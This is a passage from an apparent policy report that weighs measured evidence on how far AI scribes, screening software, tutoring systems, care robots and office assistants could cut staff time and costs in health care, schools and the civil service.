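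A third mistake is to treat people's impressions as measured minutes. HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout* describes a before-and-after survey in which clinicians reported spending 0.9 fewer hours on documentation after hours. In the computer logs that Rotenstein and colleagues analysed, after-hours work fell by 3 minutes per eight patient hours, too little to distinguish from no change. The clinicians' reports may still be sincere, because writing from a draft may be so much less tiring that it feels faster than it is. Relief from exhaustion is valuable in itself, but it doesn't give managers extra staff time to schedule.

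Times taken from logs can also be wrong, because a note may sit open on the screen while the doctor does something else. Tan, Rafi and colleagues avoided this problem in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) by placing observers in the room for 169 consultations in Singapore. With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but total time per patient hardly changed, from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes. Doctors spent 77 per cent of the consultation looking at the patient with the scribe, compared with 70 per cent without it. The study had only nine clinicians, all experienced users, who chose which sessions to do with the scribe.

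Most of these studies used software from 2023 to 2025, and newer scribes probably make fewer errors. But even a scribe that halved documentation time for every patient would save the British resident doctors at most about a fifth of their hours, and less in practice, because the 43 per cent figure also includes chasing test results. Halving all of nurses' record-keeping would save between 4 and 5 per cent of the shift, and these trials did not test scribes on nursing records.

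### Reading scans

AI has saved a much larger share of the work in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, AI software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

The trial randomised more than 100,000 women. The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Some of the extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, which suggests that cutting the number of readings did not increase the number of dangerous tumours missed.

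This is probably the best evidence in medicine that AI can take over skilled work without a loss of quality. But the trial measured the number of readings, not the time they took, and radiologists may spend longer on images that the software has marked as suspicious. The saving came from dropping the second reader. American clinics generally use only one, so the software would have to clear some scans alone to save the same work there. Reading is also only one step in screening. Someone still has to position the woman at the machine, examine her again if the image looks suspicious, and operate if she has cancer.

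### Advice, triage and prescriptions

Language models now do very well on medical examinations, but this does not show that they could replace a large share of consultations. In an experiment at the University of Oxford, researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help, which is the decision that triage staff make. Models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. They did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

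The experiment used models from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. Exam results are still incomplete evidence of how well a model would work with patients, because exam questions leave out the task of dealing with someone who describes their symptoms badly.

AI advice to clinicians has a better record. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without software that checked clinicians' decisions as they entered them. Clinicians with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. This improves the quality of care but isn't evidence of shorter visits, and warnings that make clinicians reconsider may lengthen them.

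Renewing prescriptions is a more promising candidate for full automation, since the doctor has already made the diagnosis and much of the work is checking that nothing has changed. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. If the pilot works, automation could remove a whole task instead of shortening one, but renewals are only part of the administrative work in the table.

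### Robots in nursing homes

The main work in long-term care is physical. In one of the two nursing homes Qian studied, care workers spent 29 minutes, or 6 per cent, of an eight-hour shift moving residents between beds and chairs. In the other, they spent 35 minutes helping people eat and drink. *Time in Care for Older People Living in Nursing Homes*, an earlier study, timed each activity separately and found that a shower took about 18 minutes and a toilet visit about 4.

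The care robots in regular use by late 2026 mostly do narrower jobs. Sensors in or near the bed alert staff when a resident gets up or stops breathing normally. Mobile hoists and wearable supports take some of the weight when a carer lifts someone. Delivery robots carry meals, linen and medicines, which could help in hospitals. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* cites a study in which transport took up 10.5 per cent of nurses' time, but that includes taking patients to tests, which is harder to hand over to a robot than delivering food.

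Lifting aids protect carers' backs, but a carer still has to be there, and lifting may even take longer with them. In the Australian homes, setting up equipment such as slings and shower chairs already took 31 to 38 minutes per shift, more than moving the residents did. The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese nursing home try out a lifting robot, a robotic seal and a small humanoid. He found that the machines created work for staff, who had to fetch, set up and supervise them. The carers soon stopped using the lifting robot much because they found it slow and thought it came between them and the residents.

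Japan has subsidised care robots for years, so it offers the best evidence on staffing. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka compared nursing homes in regions with more and less generous subsidies. This helps separate the effect of robots from that of good management, since well-run homes may be keener to buy them. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. In later work that followed homes over time, they again found higher employment in homes with robots, most clearly with monitoring robots. They also found less use of restraints and fewer pressure sores.

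Those results are good for residents and staff, but they suggest that robots did not lower the wage bill. Robots seem to have helped short-staffed homes fill posts and improve care. However, subsidised regions may differ in other ways, and the robots studied were much less capable than the newest prototypes.

One such prototype is AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo. In 2025 its developers showed it rolling a man onto his side, as a carer does to change an incontinence pad. Its lead researcher did not expect it to be ready for care homes until about 2030, when it would initially cost at least 10 million yen (roughly $67,000). Washing and dressing someone is harder than handling boxes because the person may be frightened or in pain, may pull away, and has skin that tears easily. A robot with a success rate acceptable in a warehouse could therefore injure someone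 every day.

A cheaper and safer first step may be to use robots for tasks that don't involve handling residents. Making beds, moving linen, restocking trolleys and setting up equipment took 17.6 per cent of the Australian carers' time, and errors such as dropping a towel would not hurt anyone. For budgets covering the next few years, it is reasonable to assume that people will still do nearly all of the washing, dressing and feeding, while robots take over some of the fetching and carrying, but that assumption is much less secure over 20 years.

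### What AI cannot do, may not do, or should not do

Bastani and colleagues give three reasons to expect slower automation in public services than in the market sector: the mix of tasks, regulation, and people's preference for dealing with a human being. An analyst should record which of these reasons apply to each task, because the three will change at different speeds.

Better technology can overcome only the first limit, which applies to washing and dressing. In most places, prescription renewal falls under the second, the legal limit, and Utah had to relax its rules to allow the pilot. Letting AI read clear mammograms without any radiologist would need a similar change. Legal limits often exist for good reasons, including the need for someone to answer for a mistake, but they can be lifted within a year.

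Patients' preferences are harder to measure. In Tan's study, none of the 39 patients who answered a survey felt uncomfortable with the scribe, and 27 said the doctor had focused on them more. But they were still seeing a doctor, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would feel about seeing only software.

Some conversation in nursing homes is administrative work that AI could help with, and some is part of the care. The Australian carers spent about two hours of each shift talking with residents. They spent another two hours or so, and in one home nearly three, passing on information about residents to each other. Software could take over part of this information sharing, for example by preparing a summary for the next shift, and few residents would mind. But talking with a carer is often the only company a resident has that day, so cutting this time would raise measured productivity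 by removing part of the service.

### Welfare services compared with the rest of the economy

Researchers usually judge whether AI would narrow the productivity gap by using an exposure index to compare sectors. The index rates how far AI could help with or take over the work in each occupation.

Nordström Skans, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *Personalförsörjningen i välfärdssektorn* (staffing in the welfare sector), ranked Swedish occupations by an existing index of AI exposure and averaged the ranks over all employees in each sector. Teachers, nurses, care staff and police officers were generally less exposed than other workers, and the welfare sector as a whole ranked clearly below the rest of the economy. The difference narrowed somewhat between 2013 and 2022 but remained substantial. They conclude that productivity will probably grow more slowly in welfare services than elsewhere,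 and that AI may therefore increase the sector's need for staff relative to other sectors. In the summary of their longer report, *SNS Economic Policy Council Report 2026. Staffing in the Welfare Sector*, they say they partly share the hopes for AI but that the result "can be exactly the opposite".

The index ranks occupations but does not measure how far apart they are, so a finance ministry cannot use it to estimate whether the productivity gap will widen by a tenth of a percentage point a year or by a full point. It also measures what AI could do, which may differ greatly from what employers use it for. The comparison stops in 2022, before most workplaces had language models, and Nordström Skans and colleagues urge caution because nobody knows how the technology will develop.

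Even so, the time-use studies support their conclusion, at least for nursing and social care. AI is best at work with text and images, and ward nurses and care workers spend little of their day on either. Swedish local authorities have described a scenario in which elderly care needs 32 per cent more employees by 2032. Abolishing all record-keeping in the Australian nursing homes would have freed 3 per cent of the carers' time. Hospital doctors are an exception because so much of their work is paperwork, but an average for "welfare services" hides this difference.

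The table below lists the estimates by task. These savings may not lower budgets, since staff may spend the time on other work.

| Task | Share of hours | Measured effect of AI or robots | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' notes | Part of the 43% that British resident doctors spend on administration | 2–10% less time in the UCLA trial; 10% less in Rotenstein and colleagues | Strong that the average saving is small |
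| Nurses' records | About 9% on Italian wards | Not tested in the scribe trials above | Weak |
| Reading mammograms | A large part of a screening radiologist's work | 44% fewer readings | Strong, but for readings and not minutes |
| Diagnosis and advice | Rarely timed separately | 13–16% fewer errors in Nairobi | Moderate for quality, weak for time |
| Renewing prescriptions | Part of administration | Pilot in Utah | Too early to judge |
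| Monitoring residents | Rarely timed separately | More staff employed in Japanese homes with robots, and better care | Moderate |
| Moving residents | About 6% of a shift in one Australian home | Less strain, but the carer stays | Weak for time |
| Washing, dressing, feeding and toileting | Most of the 31% that Australian carers spend on direct care | Prototypes only | Weak |
| Talking with residents | About two hours of an eight-hour shift | Not a saving if residents value it | Depends on what residents want |

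## Which teaching tasks AI can take over

AI could take over more of a teacher's work than of a ward nurse's or care worker's, because planning, marking and paperwork fill a good part of a teacher's week. The OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025), which draws on an international survey of teachers, puts classroom teaching at only 43 per cent of a full-time lower secondary teacher's hours. Planning takes 14 per cent, marking 9 per cent and administration 6 per cent. The other 28 per cent includes meetings, talking to parents, and looking after pupils' welfare and behaviour. Teachers estimated these hours themselves, so the shares are less reliable than the stopwatch figures for hospitals. The shares also vary a lot between countries. Administration takes about 12 per cent of a teacher's time in Korea and 3 per cent or less in Romania.

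In England, full-time teachers worked 50.1 hours a week in 2025 and taught for 23.3 of them, according to the government's survey of teachers' working lives (*WLTL Wave 4 research report*). Of the teachers and middle leaders who answered, 71 per cent said they spent too much time on general administration, and 59 per cent said the same of following up bad behaviour. AI can draft the report on a fight, but a teacher still has to talk to the pupils involved.

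University lecturers spend an even smaller share of their time in class. When John Ziker tracked 30 academics at Boise State University in 2014, instruction took about 12 per cent of their working days, preparation another 12 per cent, and marking and running courses 11 per cent. Meetings and email took 30 per cent. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that AI could help with much of an academic's week. But a lecturer can already teach 300 students at once, so a university's teaching costs depend more on seminars, supervision and marking than on lectures.

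Nurseries are at the other extreme, since parents pay mostly for an adult to watch their child. England allows at most three children under the age of two per member of staff. A nursery with 12 babies therefore needs four staff to look after them, even if software writes every note to parents.

### Planning, marking and paperwork

The best evidence on lesson planning comes from an English trial. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports on 68 randomised schools, with 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13. For ten weeks, one group planned lessons with ChatGPT and a short online guide, while the other avoided generative AI. According to a summary by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that co-funded the trial, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning, 31 per cent less than the other group's 81.5 minutes. A panel of experts judged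 the lesson materials without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and found no sign of lower quality.

The 25 minutes saved is a large cut in one task but under 1 per cent of a 50-hour week. The trial covered only some of each teacher's lessons, so the full saving could be bigger. If AI cut all planning time by 31 per cent, the average teacher in the OECD survey would save a little over 4 per cent of working time. Only about a third of teachers used AI in their teaching in 2024. If they alone had saved that much, the average saving across all teachers would have been about 1.4 per cent.

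Teachers' own estimates are much higher. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI at least once a week said it saved them 5.9 hours a week. They were counting more tasks than planning, but they were also keen users, and the survey had no control group.

It is harder to judge how much time AI saves on marking, because researchers have mostly tested whether it gives the same marks as teachers. Teachers also learn from marking which pupils have misunderstood the lesson, so a school that automates marking needs another way to give teachers that information. The table is based on the generous assumptions that every teacher uses AI and that it halves the time they spend on both marking and administration.

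| Task | Share of hours | Cut in time | Share of the week saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching in class | 43% | None | 0 |
| Planning | 14% | 31%, as in the English trial | 4.3% |
| Marking | 9% | Half (assumed) | 4.5% |
| Administration | 6% | Half (assumed) | 3.0% |
| Everything else | 28% | None (assumed) | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | About 12% |

Twelve per cent of an English teacher's week is about six hours, so the Gallup figure is possible. But only the planning row is based on a trial.

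### Why the school still needs as many teachers

Six hours a week would make a real difference to a tired teacher. It would not, by itself, let the school employ fewer of them, because the timetable determines how many it needs:

teachers needed = (pupils × weekly lesson hours per pupil) ÷ (class size × weekly hours each teacher teaches)

Planning time does not appear in the formula. A school with 1,000 pupils, 25 hours of lessons a week, classes of 25 and teachers who each teach 20 hours needs 50 teachers. If AI did all their planning and marking, it would still need 50. The number falls only if the school changes something in the formula:

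- If each teacher teaches 22 hours instead of 20, it needs about 45.5 teachers.
- If classes grow from 25 to 28 pupils, it needs about 44.6.
- If pupils spend two and a half of their 25 hours with software instead of a teacher, it needs 45, plus somebody to supervise those sessions.

Saving teachers time doesn't necessarily change how much they teach. In England's survey, the working week of full-time teachers fell by 1.1 hours between 2024 and 2025, while their teaching hours stayed at 23.3. AI may have contributed to the fall, though so may other changes in schools.

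A school could ask teachers to spend some of that time giving extra lessons. Iceland's 2014 collective agreement, described by the OECD, allows a rough estimate of the saving. In the agreement's baseline model, a full-time teacher spends 641 hours a year teaching and 395 preparing. Suppose AI cuts preparation by 31 per cent and teachers use all the saved time to give more lessons, which also need some preparation. Each could then teach about 727 hours a year, and the country would need about 12 per cent fewer teachers for the same lessons. This is a much larger saving than schools have achieved with AI, and it would require a new agreement with the teachers. Many would object, with some reason, that teaching 25 teenagers is harder than preparing lessons for the same length of time.

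Larger classes don't automatically save money either. Singapore has larger classes than most countries, but it uses them partly to give teachers fewer lessons and more time for planning and training.

### Tutoring with an adult in charge

Replacing paid tutors with AI would save money most directly, since a tutor usually works with one pupil at a time. But many of the trials with good results kept the tutor or teacher and added AI.

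One of the largest trials, run by Stanford University researchers, tested Tutor CoPilot with 900 American tutors and 1,800 pupils. While chatting online with a pupil, a tutor could ask the software for suggestions on what to ask or explain next. Pupils whose tutors had the software were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The software cost about $20 per tutor per year, while intensive human tutoring in American schools often costs more than $1,000 per pupil. The tutoring company still had to pay every tutor, so the software improved tutoring but did not make it cheaper.

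A British trial came closer to replacing the tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, followed 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When pupils in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's teaching model. Human tutors checked each LearnLM message before it was sent. They approved 76 per cent of its drafts with little or no change, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

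Pupils helped by LearnLM solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. The plausible difference ranged from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 points better, so the evidence that LearnLM's help is about as good as a human tutor alone is stronger than the evidence that it is better. Pupils who got only a pre-written hint solved the problem 56.2 per cent of the time, and such hints cost almost nothing once written.

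The cost of this kind of tutoring depends on how many pupils one tutor can supervise. Most of the tutors said LearnLM was most useful for letting them help several pupils at once. If a tutor could handle three conversations instead of one, the labour cost of each would fall by two-thirds. But tutors switched between supervising and tutoring during the same lessons, so the trial could not measure this. Removing the tutors might also be risky, because they most often changed LearnLM's drafts when it kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience.

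Even cheap AI tutors would save most state schools little money, because few of their pupils have a human tutor to replace. In January 2026 the British government announced plans for AI tutoring tools that could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year in England. If the tools work, these pupils will gain tutoring that many of their better-off classmates already get privately, but the school's wage bill will stay the same. Estonia's AI Leap also adds to ordinary lessons. It began in September 2025 by giving about 20,000 upper secondary pupils access to AI and training their teachers.

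Teachers also stayed in charge in two large classroom trials in Africa. In Nigeria, World Bank economists tested a six-week after-school programme in which pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers guided them. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations relative to pupils outside the programme, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. The programme gave pupils extra hours of teaching, which probably explains part of the gain.

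The trial in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) avoided that problem by using AI within normal lessons. It randomised 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils, and asked teachers in half of them to use Gemini in every second lesson for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, with a wide confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49. The teachers prepared each lesson, set pupils to work in pairs and led a discussion at the end, and Google called their contribution as essential as the software. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most, so weaker pupils might lose out if a school used AI to reduce the time teachers spend with a class.

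### When students use AI without guidance

AI can also make students learn less. In a trial with roughly 1,000 Turkish high school pupils, Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that these pupils did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. They seem to have relied on GPT-4 instead of learning to solve the problems themselves.

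Other research has also found that AI can help students complete their work without helping them learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), an AI tutor for mathematical proofs raised homework scores but not exam scores. A school that judges an AI tutor by its pupils' homework could therefore buy one that doesn't help them learn.

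Better design can prevent at least some of the harm. Bastani's team also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers. Pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had no AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identified six experiments that tried to steer students towards using the same AI tool for help instead of answers. In four of them, the steered students scored higher on later tests.

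Even an ordinary chatbot can help if students keep doing the work themselves. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half, chosen at random, use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher a week later without AI, although chance could explain the gap. Students who had asked ChatGPT for explanations kept their advantage, while the few who had let it write the essay did not. That comparison is weak because students chose how to use ChatGPT.

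Both groups in that experiment studied for about the same time, whereas pupils doing homework can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which AI mostly harmed those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as those without it scored just as well. Teachers may therefore help partly by making pupils put in the time, which is difficult for software that pupils can close. Most people who signed up for free online university courses in the 2010s, for example, never finished them.

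The most encouraging counterexample to the evidence of harm comes from universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray et al., 2026) followed 7,200 students, mainly in applied maths, data and business courses. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. In exams without AI, scores in the classes that got the tools immediately rose by about 0.3 standard deviations relative to the classes still waiting.

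Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. They may be right, but the trial had no group with a standard chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of good design from the effect of AI in general. The trial also did not reduce staffing. One instructor reported fewer emails and visits from students, which would save some time, but designing and adjusting the tools also took time.

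In 14 earlier experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. That is about twice the median effect of educational interventions. But the experiments differ widely, and many lasted only hours or weeks.

Continuing improvements in AI tutors may matter more for the cost disease than any single result. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial with 770 high school pupils learning to program, all of whom had an AI tutor. Pupils for whom the system also chose the next practice problem scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than those who got the problems in a fixed order, with no extra work for teachers. If developers can keep finding gains like this, schools' productivity could rise year after year, whereas a one-off cut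 in planning time would raise it only once.

### Using the gains to employ fewer teachers

A school becomes more productive when its pupils learn more from the same number of teachers, even if its budget is no smaller. To turn that gain into a smaller budget, the school would have to cut some teaching and use AI to make up for the loss.

Research on class size allows a rough estimate of how many teachers AI could replace. In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young children to classes of either 13 to 17 or 22 to 25 pupils, and those in the small classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. This is close to the average gain from AI. If AI exactly offset the effect of moving from a class of 15 to one of 23, a school could get the same results with about a third fewer teachers.

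That would be an enormous saving, but it is much too early to plan on it. The Tennessee pupils were about five to nine years old, while most of the AI trials involved teenagers or adults. Most schools also start from classes of well over 15, and nobody knows whether AI would make up for raising class sizes from 25 to 38. Above all, the main classroom trials compared classes of similar sizes with and without AI. A finance ministry that wants to know whether AI can lower the cost of schooling should fund a trial that compares large classes that use AI with ordinary classes that don't.

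There is a little more evidence on replacing hours of teaching. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, in random order. They learned about twice as much from the AI tutor, usually in less time. This was a demanding comparison because the class was a good one, with active exercises and not just a lecture. But the instructors had carefully scripted the AI's explanations, the experiment covered only two lessons, and Harvard students need less pushing to study than most 14-year-olds.

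If schools moved a fifth of lessons to software and paid assistants half a teacher's wage to supervise them, the staff cost of lessons would fall by 10 per cent. If each assistant also supervised a group twice as large, it would fall by 15 per cent. Both figures leave out the cost of devices and software and assume that pupils learn as much as they did with the teacher.

### Schools that teach mainly with software

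A few private schools say they have already made this change. The best known is Alpha School, a chain that began in Texas. It advertises that pupils use software to cover their academic subjects in two hours a day, learn at twice the usual speed and score near the top of the country in standardised tests. Pupils spend the afternoons on projects and practical skills. Adults called guides motivate them but do not give conventional lessons.

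Whether such a school is evidence that AI lowers costs depends on who its pupils are, how many adults it employs and what it charges. In 2025 Alpha charged $40,000 a year in Austin and $75,000 in San Francisco, several times what an American public school spends per pupil. Families who can pay this differ from others in ways that affect results. Alpha measures how fast its pupils improve as well as how high they score, which removes some of this bias, but children with ambitious parents may improve faster in ordinary schools too.

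Alpha's staffing also suggests there was no saving. A parent who reviewed the school for the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025, and largely admired it, reported that it had more adults per pupil than ordinary schools. Guides also earned more than most teachers. The academic work usually took about three hours. The learning platform at that time worked more like a sophisticated checklist with timed revision than a chatbot, and rewards for pupils were an important part of the system.

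The figures for David Game College, a private school in London, look similar. In 2024 it opened what it called a teacherless class for about 20 pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16. Three learning coaches looked after them, or about one adult for every seven pupils, compared with about one teacher for every 17 in English state secondary schools. The fee was about £27,000 a year.

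These schools may still teach well, and their software could spread to schools with fewer adults. Publicly funded versions would be a better test. Arizona has approved an online charter school on Alpha's model, while Pennsylvania turned down a similar application in January 2025, calling the model untested. If such a school admits pupils by lottery, researchers could compare the applicants who got in with those who did not. Together with the school's spending per pupil, the results would show whether software had lowered the cost of an education of the same quality.

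## Turning saved staff time into lower cost

Saving a tenth of a hospital's staff time does not cut its costs by a tenth. The hospital also pays for medicines, buildings and equipment, and its staff may spend the saved time on something else. The fall in unit cost comes from multiplying four numbers:

fall in unit cost = share of hours the task takes × cut in time on the task × staff share of cost × share of freed time that becomes a smaller wage bill

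Suppose record-keeping takes 25 per cent of a service's staff hours and AI cuts that time by 40 per cent, which frees 10 per cent of all staff hours. If staff account for 70 per cent of the service's cost, unit cost can fall by at most 7 per cent. If managers use only half of the freed time to cut the wage bill, unit cost falls by 3.5 per cent.

In the two-sector example, relative unit cost rises by about 1.5 per cent a year. A 7 per cent saving offsets about five years of that rise, and a 3.5 per cent saving offsets about two and a half years.

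The example is optimistic for health care. American clinicians who adopted AI scribes saved roughly 2 per cent of their working hours. If a hospital's entire staff saved that much, its unit cost could fall by at most 1.4 per cent, which is less than it rises in a year.

### What happens to the freed time

A cash-releasing saving lowers the budget needed for the same service. Many good uses of freed staff time don't lower that budget. The table shows what a hospital could do with the 10 per cent of hours freed in the example, assuming its other costs rise in line with the number of patients.

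| Use of the freed time | Patients treated | Cost per patient | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for fewer staff hours | Same | 7% lower | 7% lower |
| Treat more patients | 11% more | 7% lower | 3% higher |
| Spend longer with each patient | Same | Same | Same |
| Stop working unpaid overtime | Same | Same | Same |

In the second row, each treatment costs less, but the hospital needs more money because the extra patients need medicines and meals. The last two rows may matter most to patients and staff, though they would not change a finance ministry's accounts. A common mistake is to multiply the freed hours by the hourly wage and call the result a saving. That calculation gives the same figure for all four rows.

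### What stops time from becoming money

Staffing ratios can prevent saved staff time from lowering costs at all, as they do for babies in English nurseries. The government could relax the ratio, but it could have done that without AI, and parents might reasonably object.

Licensing rules can turn a saving into an extra cost. Suppose a doctor who costs £60 an hour takes ten minutes to make a decision, and a nurse who costs £30 an hour could make it equally well in ten minutes with AI. Having the nurse decide cuts the cost from £10 to £5. If the law requires the doctor to spend two minutes approving the decision, the cost is £7. If the doctor has to repeat the whole assessment, the cost is £15, which is £5 more than without the software.

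Shifts are also hard to divide. Ten per cent of an eight-hour shift is 48 minutes, but a nurse may save it as two minutes on each of 24 notes, which doesn't allow the shift to end early. A ward with five nurses on duty gains the equivalent of half a nurse. Ten such wards gain the equivalent of five nurses, but the hospital can reduce its staff by five only if the remaining nurses move between wards. A small care home with two carers at night may be unable to cut staff, because some residents need two people to lift them. Large organisations with interchangeable staff, such as tax offices and hospital billing departments, should find it much easier to use the saved time to cut staff costs.

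Software and checking reduce the saving further. If an average worker costs £50,000 a year, half of the freed time in the example is worth £2,500. Suppose staff need a quarter of the saved time to check the software's drafts, and that licences, training and support cost £500 per worker. The saving then falls to £1,375, or 1.9 per cent of the service's cost instead of 3.5. Trials that time the whole task already include checking, so an analyst who uses their results should not subtract checking time again.

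Hospitals sometimes lose the saving by running the old process alongside the new one. In *Productivity plan*, a paper for the board of NHS England, which runs the English health service, O'Mahony (2026) admits that new technology has too often created duplicate processes and more administration. The Health Foundation (2026) says in *Breaking the cycle* that the NHS struggles to sustain improvements because of short-term planning and fragmented accountability. These two problems make it harder to spend money on new software this year when the saving may appear in another department's budget three years later.

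A service with a long queue will usually use freed staff time to treat patients who are waiting. According to Healthcare Management's *Higher hospital productivity not resulting in large fall in wait times*, the English waiting list for planned hospital treatment fell only from 7.5 million to 7.4 million between March 2024 and March 2025, although productivity grew faster than the government's target. Few health ministers would choose to cut nursing jobs while the list is that long.

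### Minutes saved in the civil service

The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, show how hard it is to turn saved staff time into lower costs. Office work should be an easy case, since it involves a lot of text and no physical care of patients.

The largest trial, described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), covered 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day (Horton, 2025, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*). With staff at 70 per cent of cost, this could lower unit cost by 4 per cent if every minute saved reduced spending on staff. The government hopes for £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector, and AI is central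 to its plan.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, also looked for effects beyond time saved. It had 1,000 Copilot licences for three months (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Its evaluators found small time savings in most uses, with the largest in written work, but some other tasks took longer with Copilot. They found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive (Civil Service World, 2025, *Copilot*). A three-month trial could easily miss a small improvement, but without evidence of one, the department had no saving to put in its budget.

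The Department for Work and Pensions ran a longer trial, from October 2024 to March 2025, with 3,549 staff, mainly in central office jobs. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that they saved an average of 19 minutes a day and that 73 per cent said the quality of their work had improved. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the department did not hand out licences at random or measure the work beforehand, and it relied on what staff reported. As with AI scribes, such reports may overstate the time saved.

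The NHS is adopting Copilot on a larger scale. It began giving the tool to 505,000 staff in June 2026, after a reported saving of 43 minutes a day in a trial with 30,000 people, according to *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026). If everyone saved that much, the total would equal the working time of about 48,000 full-time staff. At the Department for Work and Pensions' figure of 19 minutes, it would equal that of about 21,000. An analyst could check whether any of this will lower the budget by asking which posts the NHS will leave unfilled, and from what date.

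### England's health service and its 2 per cent target

The government's 2025 spending plans require the English NHS to raise its productivity by 2 per cent a year. O'Mahony puts the historical average at about 0.6 per cent and values the required improvement at £17 billion. The official forecast for productivity growth in the whole economy is only 1 per cent a year by 2030. If both rates held, NHS productivity would grow faster than the economy's instead of slower, and health care would become relatively cheaper.

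NHS productivity grew by 2.7 per cent in 2024/25. For 2025/26, the Shelford Group's *NHS Productivity & Finance*, a dashboard from an association of large teaching hospitals, gives growth of 3.6 per cent overall and 3.0 per cent in acute hospitals. These figures come from NHS England's own experimental data. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which measures productivity differently, recorded a 1.5 per cent fall for the second quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Management's *'We're turning a corner', Streeting hails NHS productivity growth*. The ONS advises against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

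Even if NHS England's figures are right, they are weak evidence that the cost disease is over. Productivity fell by about a quarter in 2020/21, during the pandemic, and much of the recent growth has made up for that fall. The 2025/26 improvements came largely from tighter management, such as shorter hospital stays, fuller use of operating theatres and bringing weaker hospitals closer to the better ones. These gains run out as hospitals catch up. O'Mahony expects technology to provide more of the growth after that.

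One of her examples is Dora, an AI system that telephones patients three weeks after a simple cataract operation, asks about their symptoms and answers common questions. The NHS provided about 53 million outpatient follow-up appointments in 2024/25 for £9 billion, or roughly £170 each. If AI replaced a tenth of them at no cost, the saving would be £900 million, just under 0.5% of the health department's day-to-day budget. O'Mahony writes about treating more patients with the same workforce and reinvesting the money elsewhere, which fits the second row of the table rather than a smaller budget.

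#### Why the reported savings are larger than the productivity gains

The NHS also publishes figures for "efficiencies and savings", which are easy to confuse with productivity. Local NHS organisations planned £11.1 billion of these for 2025/26, or 7.1 per cent of their funding. In *NHS*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Merron (2026) explains that this percentage is far above the 2 per cent target because it includes one-off savings and cuts in agency staff costs, which the productivity figures leave out. When local organisations submitted their plans, 44 per cent of the savings were at high risk of not happening, according to NHS England's *Month 12 financial position 2025/26*.

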